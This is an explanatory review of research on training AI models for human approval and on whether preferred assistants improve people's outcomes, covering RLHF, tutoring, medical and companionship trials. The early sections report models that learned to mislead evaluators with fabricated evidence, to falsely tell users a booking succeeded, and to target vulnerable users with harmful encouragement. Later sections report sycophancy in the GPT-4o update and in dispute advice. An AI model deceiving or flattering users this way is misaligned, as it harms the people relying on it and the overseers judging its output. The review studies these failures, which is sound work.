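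The evidence that the growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact shape. A logarithm fits the data almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, while linear growth fits badly. The proof assumes that the quality of one answer is independent of the quality of another, and the experiments used selection or reweighting of existing answers instead of reinforcement learning.

### Convincing answers and correct answers

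In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged whether the output was correct, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Wen and colleagues already knew the right answers, so they could compare the evaluators' approval with correctness.

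| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward model trained on judgments of such answers | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

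Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After training, the models defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable made-up evidence. Their faulty programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own, and the programs often passed them.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* appeared to show that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded otherwise in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the training software cut them to 482, leaving too little information to answer the question in 86% to 88% of examples. The reward model received none of the passage. The answering model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and the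 reward model could reward only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

They then corrected one of the three cases, which used the reward model trained on Arena votes. They gave both models the full passages, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text caused most of the problem.

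Some of the original findings still hold after the correction. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, for which the software had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. Wen and colleagues told them that they had limited the information deliberately to imitate hurried human checking, but the original paper does not mention this. The evaluators did accept more wrong answers, so the study still shows what approval training can do when the reward model can't check the facts, but it is poor evidence about a normal training run. In the corrected run, a reward model built on people's votes raised correctness by 23 points.

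### Thumbs and hearts

A model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers. But when users rate their own conversations, the model can adapt to what they have revealed about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this risk by training Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users.

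In one setting, the user asks the chatbot to book a trip, and the booking software returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to rate the chatbot badly for mentioning the error, and within a few rounds of training, the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users discuss a problem such as drug use with a therapy chatbot and reward it for encouraging them, and the model learned to encourage them.

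Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users respond well to such encouragement. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. Average ratings would hardly reveal this. If 70% of conversations normally get a thumbs-up and manipulation raises that to 100% for 2% of users, the overall rate rises to 70.6%, which a company would probably count as a small success. Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change either.

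The safeguards worked only partly. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another model reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model began talking users out of their trips instead.

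Every user in this experiment was a language model told how to react, and Williams and colleagues admit that one of their four settings is unrealistic. The experiment therefore can't show how many real users would reward such behavior. It does show that a model can learn through training to identify a small group of such users if they exist. Versions of Google's Gemma 2 with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior, but all the models tested are weak by the standards of 2026.

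*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar divergence in a simulated marketplace. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, but the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4% to 10%.

Meta has tried something similar on real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which of the Meta AI chatbot's answers would receive a heart emoji. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to win hearts, the reward model's predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in hearts.

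They then trained two versions of Llama 3 70B with hearts as part of the reward, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety. In a live A/B test, the version with a small weight on hearts received 9.7% more of them than the baseline, and the version with a weight three times as large received 28% more. Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand, so a 28% rise means roughly three more hearts per 10,000 messages.

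Helpfulness and safety scores fell as the weight on hearts increased. Users often gave a heart at the end of a friendly conversation, and when over-optimized, the model started adding closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues consider the smaller weight a healthy balance because it lowered the helpfulness score only slightly. But that score comes from another reward model trained on expert raters' preferences. The trial shows that pleasing users can conflict with pleasing experts, but it did not measure which version helped people more.

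### Warmer answers with more mistakes

People often approve of warmth, as the Arena's analysis of tone suggested. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested the effects of training for it directly. They took real conversations with chatbots, had each answer rewritten in a warmer style meant to preserve the content, and trained five models to imitate the rewritten answers. An earlier version of the study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that the training set contained 3,667 pairs of messages.

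The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests of factual and medical knowledge. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across tests and models was 7.4 points, and the original error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the tests.

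The warm models did worse when the user seemed to need support. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when a message expressed sadness, and it was 11 points when the user stated a false belief along with the question. For example, a warm model might comfort a sad user who thinks the Earth is flat and then agree that it is.

Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect to 7.0 points. Three models trained on cold, blunt versions of the same answers performed about as well as the originals or better, so retraining alone did not explain the errors. Instructing two of the models to be warm, without retraining them, also increased errors, though less consistently.

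Standard benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. Scores on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics hardly changed, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on one of the two. These tests rarely require a model to contradict someone who is upset.

None of these models was trained on approval. The experiment shows that warmth, a quality people approve of, can come with errors even when no rater has rewarded the errors. It does not show that warmth always reduces accuracy, because the training rewarded only warmth, and a developer could train for both. All the models, including GPT-4o, date from 2024.

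### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's short first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on May 2, 2025.

OpenAI trains such updates with several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

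Before release, the model went through OpenAI's usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on stored tasks, generally looked good. OpenAI treats these "as a proxy for how useful our model is". In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. The company also has experienced staff talk to each new model. Some of them said its behavior felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk and had researchers working on related problems.

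OpenAI chose to release the new model because its numbers were good, despite a vague unease among its testers. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage, user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

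Afterwards OpenAI called the decision to launch "the wrong call". It promised to treat problems with a model's behavior, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy, planned an optional early trial for some updates and said it would give more weight to its testers' impressions. In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to revise how it uses feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which is still a proxy, though perhaps a better one than a thumbs-up.

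The episode shows that a model can pass offline evaluations and A/B tests and still behave in a way that its developer finds unacceptable within days. It is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said only that each change "may have played a part". It did not report the obvious test, which was to retrain the model without the thumbs signal. It also did not publish figures on how much more sycophantic the model became or measurements of what happened to the people who used it. It is unknown how many users, if any, made worse decisions that weekend.

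### Better raters, rubrics and checkable rewards

These failures all involve a crude reward, such as a vote, a heart or two easy tests, and developers can use better ones. Collecting more of the same ratings helps with random mistakes. In experiments by Aouad and colleagues, reward models still improved with more data in much the same way when about a third of the labels were scrambled. But more data does not remove a bias that raters share. If they pick the agreeable answer 55% of the time, a million more comparisons will only make the estimate of that 55% more precise. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* concludes that no amount of preference data can cure sycophancy, because a choice between two answers does not record whether the winner was better or merely more agreeable. This conclusion rests on argument rather than measurement, and it applies less to better-informed raters.

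Raters can be better informed if they see the outcome before rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) tested this with a chatbot that advises simulated shoppers. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one whose purchase lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 for a television when a suitable one was available for $400 scored 0.8.

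When shoppers rated the chatbot right after the conversation, training raised their satisfaction, but their average score fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, though neither did. When shoppers saw a simulation of what they would get before giving their rating, both satisfaction and the score improved. Language models played the shoppers, but Liang and colleagues also report gains on both measures in an online study with people. The method is most promising where the outcome is easy to simulate, and it is much easier to work out whether a television has 8K resolution than whether a pupil will remember algebra in the spring.

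With a rubric, a grader checks for specific things, such as whether a tutor gave away the solution, instead of judging which answer is better. The grader is usually a model, and its mistakes become part of the reward. If Khan Academy trained Khanmigo against its model judge, which misses 29% of replies that give away the answer, training would favor the giveaways that the judge misses, and the miss rate would rise. Williams and colleagues tested a filter similar to a rubric, which checked conversations against a list of written principles. It did not clearly outperform their other filters.

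Checkable rewards leave out approval altogether. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct instead of convincing. Correctness improved, and wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. However, their main experiment also used a checkable reward for programs, with a script that checked whether each one passed the two simplest tests. In one example, the program written before training passed 58.3% of the full set of tests. The one written after training passed only 26.8%, although it passed every test that the evaluator tried. A checkable reward therefore helps only with the parts of the job it covers, and no script can check most of what makes a condolence letter good.

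Where no complete check exists, developers can limit the damage by stopping early or by collecting fresh ratings as the model changes. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of fresh ratings by assuming that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances d add up. Training in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then adds b·d·log k to the gain. In the earlier example, training to d = 7.4 in one run gained nothing, while four rounds covering the same distance would gain 5.1. Stopping early costs less than collecting new ratings, but the developer has to know where the peak is. Finding it takes a measure of quality that the training did not use, because the reward model's own score keeps rising past the peak.

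## Do people work and learn better with the assistants they prefer?

The most convincing measure of an assistant's quality is what people accomplish with it, such as finishing a program, passing an exam or choosing the right doctor. Several controlled experiments have recorded both an outcome of this kind and a proxy that is easier to measure. Programmers worked somewhat faster with models that scored better on benchmarks, but their preferences were a less reliable guide to performance. Students valued a chatbot that lowered their exam scores. In a third trial, an AI tool for clinicians improved the rated quality of care, but patients were equally satisfied with or without it.

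In nearly all these experiments, researchers compare existing assistants. They don't train or select a model for approval and then check whether its users do better. The experiments therefore test whether a proxy and an outcome are correlated, not how the outcome changes when a developer optimizes for the proxy.

### Programmers and seven models

One experiment gave 243 people, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to solve as many short Python tasks as they could. Three groups had an autocomplete tool and four had a chatbot, with a different model for each group. An eighth group had no AI. The researchers assigned people at random, except to the GPT-4o group, which they added later.

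The researchers inferred preference from behavior. The autocomplete tool suggested code whenever a programmer stopped typing for two seconds, and the programmer could accept it by pressing Tab. The acceptance rate was 11.3% of suggestions overall. With the chatbots, programmers copied code from 35.8% of answers. Participants also rated the assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 10. Each person used only one model, so participants never chose between two assistants, as voters on the Arena do.

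Without AI, participants averaged 400 seconds per task. They were 78 seconds faster with GPT-3.5, 64 seconds faster with the larger of two Code Llama models and 60 seconds faster with GPT-4o, but 10 seconds slower with the smaller Code Llama. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and no model significantly raised the number of tasks people finished.

Speed did not rise in proportion to benchmark scores. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the larger Code Llama chatbot scored 19% higher than the smaller one, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than the larger Code Llama, but its users were only 8.3% faster. These estimates are rough because each group had only about 30 people. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8% to 38.7% faster for the first comparison and from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster for the second, so moving to GPT-3.5 may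 have helped as much as moving to the larger Code Llama. The data are better evidence that a much higher benchmark score came with a modest gain in speed than that the gains were shrinking.

The researchers' conclusion that programmers' preferences do not correlate with their performance is stronger than their evidence supports. Programmers accepted 15% of GPT-3.5's suggestions, 9% of the smaller Code Llama's and 5% of the larger one's, and copy rates followed the same order. People worked faster with the larger Code Llama than with the smaller one despite accepting and copying less from it, but chance could explain those differences in acceptance and copying. GPT-3.5 was popular and saved time, and GPT-4o, which also saved time, got the highest helpfulness rating, at 6.9. Stronger evidence for the conclusion is that participants rated chatbots as significantly more helpful than autocomplete,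 even though they worked about equally well with either.

Complaints about the larger Code Llama suggest why people disliked it. Its chat answers took about ten seconds to appear, twice as long as the others'. This annoyed users but did not measurably slow their work. More than half of the comments on its autocomplete version mentioned that it lacked context.

Acceptance is also a crude measure, because programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it laid out in the editor and then delete it. The researchers checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later, and found that suggestions from the larger Code Llama model remained more often than those from the smaller one. This retention rate matched programmers' speed better than the acceptance rate did.

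The effect of AI help also depended on the type of task. It cut the time for data manipulation by 26.3% and for editing existing code by 17.1%, but people took 11.4% longer on algorithmic puzzles. The researchers had deliberately included some puzzles that GPT-3.5 could not solve. HumanEval consists of algorithmic puzzles, so a benchmark can rank assistants roughly correctly while testing a kind of work in which they save no time.

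### A chatbot that answers and a tutor that hints

The high school experiment that Oreopoulos and Low cite as a case of harm took place in Turkey in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues studied nearly a thousand students in about fifty mathematics classes (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025). In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

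The classes differed only in the help they had during practice. Some used their books and notes, some used GPT Base (a plain chat with GPT-4), and some used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model. GPT Tutor's instructions included the correct solution, common mistakes, and a direction to give hints without revealing the answer. The scores below are out of 100.

| | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
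|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, with help | 28.4 | 13.7 points higher | 36.1 points higher |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 5.4 points lower | 0.4 points lower |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, though the exam result is compatible with a loss of anywhere from about 1 point to about 10. GPT Tutor's exam result is compatible with anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2, so its safeguards removed most or all of the harm but produced no detectable gain in learning.

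The better tutor, GPT Tutor, has the larger proxy gap here, at 36.1 + 0.4 = 36.5 points, compared with 13.7 + 5.4 = 19.1 points for GPT Base.

Two explanations for the harm are plausible. GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time, so its mistakes may have confused students, or students may have copied its answers and missed the practice. Bastani and colleagues tested the first explanation using exam problems that matched the ones GPT Base tended to get wrong. Its reasoning errors lowered practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, although there was weak evidence that its arithmetic errors did. Students' messages support the second explanation. By the last session, 36% of GPT Base students' opening messages just asked for the answer and another 26% pasted in the question, while the most common opening message to GPT Tutor was the student's own attempt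 at an answer.

A more accurate model could make this problem harder to see. On practice problems that GPT Base always solved correctly, its estimated benefit was 36 points, about the same as GPT Tutor's. So a plain chatbot running on a current model would probably look as good as a careful tutor during practice, and the difference could show up only on an exam taken without AI.

The students did not notice the harm. After each exam, a survey asked how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those with GPT Base gave about the same answers as those with books, although they had done worse. Those with GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam, which they had not. (A METR trial of experienced software developers found a similar mismatch between how fast they worked and how fast they thought they had worked.)

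The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time students would give up to have AI help. GPT Base students offered 2.2 minutes more than the book group, and GPT Tutor students offered 3.7 minutes more. Students can want help in an exam without thinking it is educational, but their answers come close to a preference between assistants. GPT Tutor, the less harmful of the two, ranked higher, though the difference is small enough to be chance. Students may be able to pick the better of two tutors and still be wrong about whether either is better than a textbook.

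Evidence that stronger models teach better is also lacking. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4, even though ChatGPT-4 scores higher on reasoning benchmarks. The analysis could have missed a real difference.

### Where medical conversations broke down

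*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. The study recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant read up to two of ten medical scenarios and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

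The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's.

When given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. They chose actions about as well as the control group did, but the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If a third of the people using the models named one, that ratio would mean about 47% of the control group did.

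Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to find out where the correct answer was lost.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Mentioned one in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Part of the loss occurred because participants gave the models too little information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information, and more symptoms came up later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

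An even larger loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, because participants often left it out of their final answers. The model suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

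Testing the models on medical exam questions would not have revealed any of this. The researchers gave them 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on licensing exams. The models usually reached the human pass mark of 60%. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded with the matching scenario.

Developers sometimes try to catch such problems by having one language model play the patient and talk to another. Bean and colleagues ran 300 of these conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, much more often than real people did. They also failed on different scenarios from real people. For the choice of action, a scenario that was 10 points easier for the simulated patients was only 2 to 3 points easier for people, and for naming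 conditions there was no relationship between the two.

The simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one. Real participants left out different symptoms, asked leading questions, and in one case withheld information to test the chatbot. A language model with the whole scenario in its instructions probably describes the case more completely than a real participant does and accepts the other model's suggestions more readily, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

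In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), the senior author, Adam Mahdi, called for tests with diverse, real users, comparable to clinical trials for new medicines. The experiment itself did not meet that standard. Participants did not have the symptoms they read about, and someone in real pain may describe it better or worse. The models also date from 2024. Newer models ask better questions in some products, but higher exam scores alone would not fix a problem in the interaction between the model and its user.

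### Tutoring that carried over to the next topic

Other trials have had better results. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi studied 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK schools. When a student got the first question of a mathematics unit wrong, Eedi's platform offered either a prewritten hint or a chat with a tutor. The tutor was either a person or LearnLM, a model trained for teaching. A human tutor approved, edited or replaced each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

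| Share of students who succeeded | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question again | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question on the topic | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Having students answer the same question again is the easiest way to measure the benefit of tutoring, but it overstates that benefit. Compared with a hint, LearnLM raised success by 27.6 points on the repeated question and by 10.0 points on the next topic. The smaller gain is still very likely real. LearnLM and the human tutors had nearly the same results on the repeated question. On the next topic LearnLM was 5.5 points ahead, though that lead is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. Students usually reached the next topic soon after the tutoring, so the trial can't show whether they remembered anything months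 later.

Students rated tutoring slightly more helpful than hints (3.9 against 3.6 out of 5), but only 27 answered the survey. The tutors' edits are better evidence about approval. Tutors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 messages unchanged. When they did edit, 44.3% of the edits adjusted the pace, usually because LearnLM kept asking questions after a student had lost patience. One tutor described a child who had the right answer and asked, "Can I go now?" These edits made the tutoring more agreeable, but they may have helped learning by keeping students engaged or hurt it by ending the questions early. The trial had no group that received LearnLM's unedited messages, so it can't separate these effects.

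Teaching safeguards may not be necessary when students use AI well. In another experiment, researchers allowed some students to use generative AI while they studied, and 69% of them did. On a knowledge test right afterward, students with access scored 6.3 percentage points higher than those without, who averaged 56.3%. Of the students with access, 44% used AI to explain difficult concepts and only 16% used it to draft answers, nearly the opposite of what happened with GPT Base. Among those who used it, 88% said it helped, and in this experiment their opinion agreed with the average result.

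### Better records and the same recovery

In the medical trials with the most encouraging results, clinicians rather than patients used the AI. Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool that runs on GPT-4o. It reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician has to open and acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can ignore its advice.

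Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. The effect looked different depending on who judged it:

- GPT-4.1, acting as a model judge, found 19% fewer diagnostic errors and 22% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult.
- Independent physicians found 16% and 13% fewer.
- Every clinician with the tool who answered a survey said it improved their care.
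- In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they weren't feeling better, a difference that could be chance.

The physicians judged care from the written record, which is itself a proxy. If an alert prompts a clinician to write down a question they had already asked, an error disappears from the record without any change in care. Some of the improvement probably came from better record-keeping of this sort, since the largest drop, 32%, was in history-taking errors. Staff from Penda and OpenAI carried out the study, and both organizations had an interest in the result.

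*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of nearly the same tool. The trial assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it and followed 9,347 patients for two weeks. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits again preferred the AI group's work. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high in that group as in the group without the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high.

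Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others, but the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The tool may have prevented as many as 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused as many as one. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one, which could still be worthwhile, especially as the AI cost only about four cents per patient. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in rare events such as hospitalization could take more than 100,000 patients.

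Patients in both groups were equally satisfied, with a median score of 4. If the expert reviewers were right that diagnosis and treatment improved, the satisfaction scores did not reflect it, probably because few patients can judge a diagnosis. A company that relied on patient preference to decide whether to keep the tool would have seen no reason to keep it.

Good advice often went unused, as it had with the public in the UK. In a sample of 1,000 red alerts, the expert panel considered 91.8% of the advice entirely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed it fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel judged their response unjustified in 71.6%. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, an earlier review of 1,469 records from 16 Kenyan clinics, found that the AI's guidance fit local guidelines 99% of the time, but clinicians left their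 notes unchanged in 62% of visits. Clinicians also did not reliably filter out bad advice. The review found actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes.

### Why some assistants helped

In the trials that went well, users usually had to do less to get good help. LearnLM received the question, the student's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and AI Consult read the notes as the clinician wrote them. Bean's participants had to work out which symptoms mattered. A chatbot that first asked a fixed set of questions could recover some of the 20 to 30 points lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, but it would not help people choose among its suggestions.

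The better tutors also left the work to the student. GPT Tutor, LearnLM and an AI tutor for a Harvard physics course all gave hints. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the Harvard tutor's developer, Gregory Kestin, told it to write only a few sentences, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first. Kestin credits these rules for the tutor's success. A student in a hurry might prefer a tutor without them, so this kind of tutor is a good test of what happens when a company optimizes for preference.

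Expert supervision is a less certain explanation. Tutors checked every message in the Eedi trial, but GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm of GPT Base though nobody checked its messages. The Kenyan clinicians also often ignored good advice. The choice of outcome explains part of the contrast too. The tutoring gains appeared on the next topic and the clinical gains in experts' ratings, both of which are easier to improve than final exam results or patients' recovery. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems in Primary Care*, a review that also covers older kinds of AI, found that only five of 11 studies reported any patient outcomes, while eight reported outcomes for clinicians.

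Only the Turkish experiment compared two designs built on the same model and tested with the same exam. But GPT Tutor differed from GPT Base in two ways, because it was given the correct solutions and also told to withhold them. The analysis of GPT Base's errors suggests that withholding answers mattered more. A third group, using a chatbot that had the solutions and gave them out freely, would have shown which difference mattered more.

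## Does a chatbot that people like leave them better off?

People also ask chatbots for help with problems such as a quarrel with a friend or a run of bad weeks, where no exam or test suite can check the answer. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) describes this use as growing. The intended outcome is that the person is better off, which researchers usually measure with standard questionnaires on mood, loneliness, anxiety and depression. These also rely on self-reports, but people report how they feel rather than whether the chatbot helped.

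Most of the trials of coding assistants, tutors and medical tools compared whole products. Two groups of researchers instead changed one trait that users like and measured the effect on both approval and an outcome.

### A chatbot that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied advice about personal disputes. It first compared 11 models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's readers had voted the poster in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

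How excessive this sycophancy is depends on which human answers count as normal. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the choice of baseline in a letter to *Science*, quoted in the blog Simanaitis Says (2026). Cheng's team agreed in its reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human baseline fits a tool that people use as an adviser, an editor and an assistant. The effects on users don't depend on that baseline, because the experiments compared two kinds of AI response with each other.

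The three experiments involved 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up to approve or disapprove. All participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7.

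| Estimated effect of approving replies | Imagined disputes (two experiments) | Real disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07, +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34, −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64, +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to come back for similar advice | +0.83, +0.96 | +0.61 |

Making the chatbot sycophantic raised users' approval of it but made them less willing to apologize or make amends. A company that compared the two versions by user approval would have kept the sycophantic one.

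An earlier preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) covered 1,604 of these people. The journal version adds an experiment that labelled identical replies as coming from either a person or an AI. Participants trusted the replies labelled as AI less and rated them lower, but were swayed by them just as much. A warm, human-like tone also made no detectable difference to participants' judgments, but whether the reply was approving did. Approving replies mentioned the other person in the dispute less often, which may partly explain their effect.

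These effects are on intentions, which are another proxy. The effect on willingness to make amends was about a third as large for real disputes as in the first experiment with imagined ones, and the effect on actual apologies could be smaller still. The messages that participants wrote to the other person are slightly better evidence. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of messages after disapproving replies and 50% after approving ones, but writing such a message for a study is easier than sending it. The researchers also heard only one side of each real dispute, and some participants may have been right not to apologize.

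The comparison included neither a neutral chatbot nor a group without a chatbot. (Cheng and colleagues found that people often read "neutral" replies as approval.) The results therefore show that an approving chatbot leaves people less willing to make amends than a disapproving one does, but not whether it leaves them less willing than if they had asked nobody.

### Liking and wanting

A single conversation also can't show whether people keep enjoying a chatbot. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone takes in an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more while liking it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern in people who talked to a chatbot every weekday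 for four weeks.

The researchers used a steering vector, a set of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B while it wrote. Adding the vector made the model more relationship-seeking, so it joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user as a friend would. The model became formal and distant when they subtracted it. They tested five strengths of the vector, λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

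Of the study's 3,534 participants, all in the UK, 2,028 enrolled for four weeks. The other 1,506 had one session and answered questions again a month later. Within each group, random assignment determined how warm the chatbot was, whether it remembered earlier conversations, and whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy.

On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the warm models 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. The warm models' lead on engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to four by the twentieth, partly because participants came to find the cold models more engaging. Developers who collect ratings after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy a friendly model a month later.

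Wanting, by contrast, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they were that their conversations had finished. Sadness was 6 points higher with warm models than with cold ones, and the difference grew over the month. Most of the overall rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access to the models. They were also about to lose the study's pay of £12 an hour, but that can't explain the difference between warm and cold models. People who had talked to warm models were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future.

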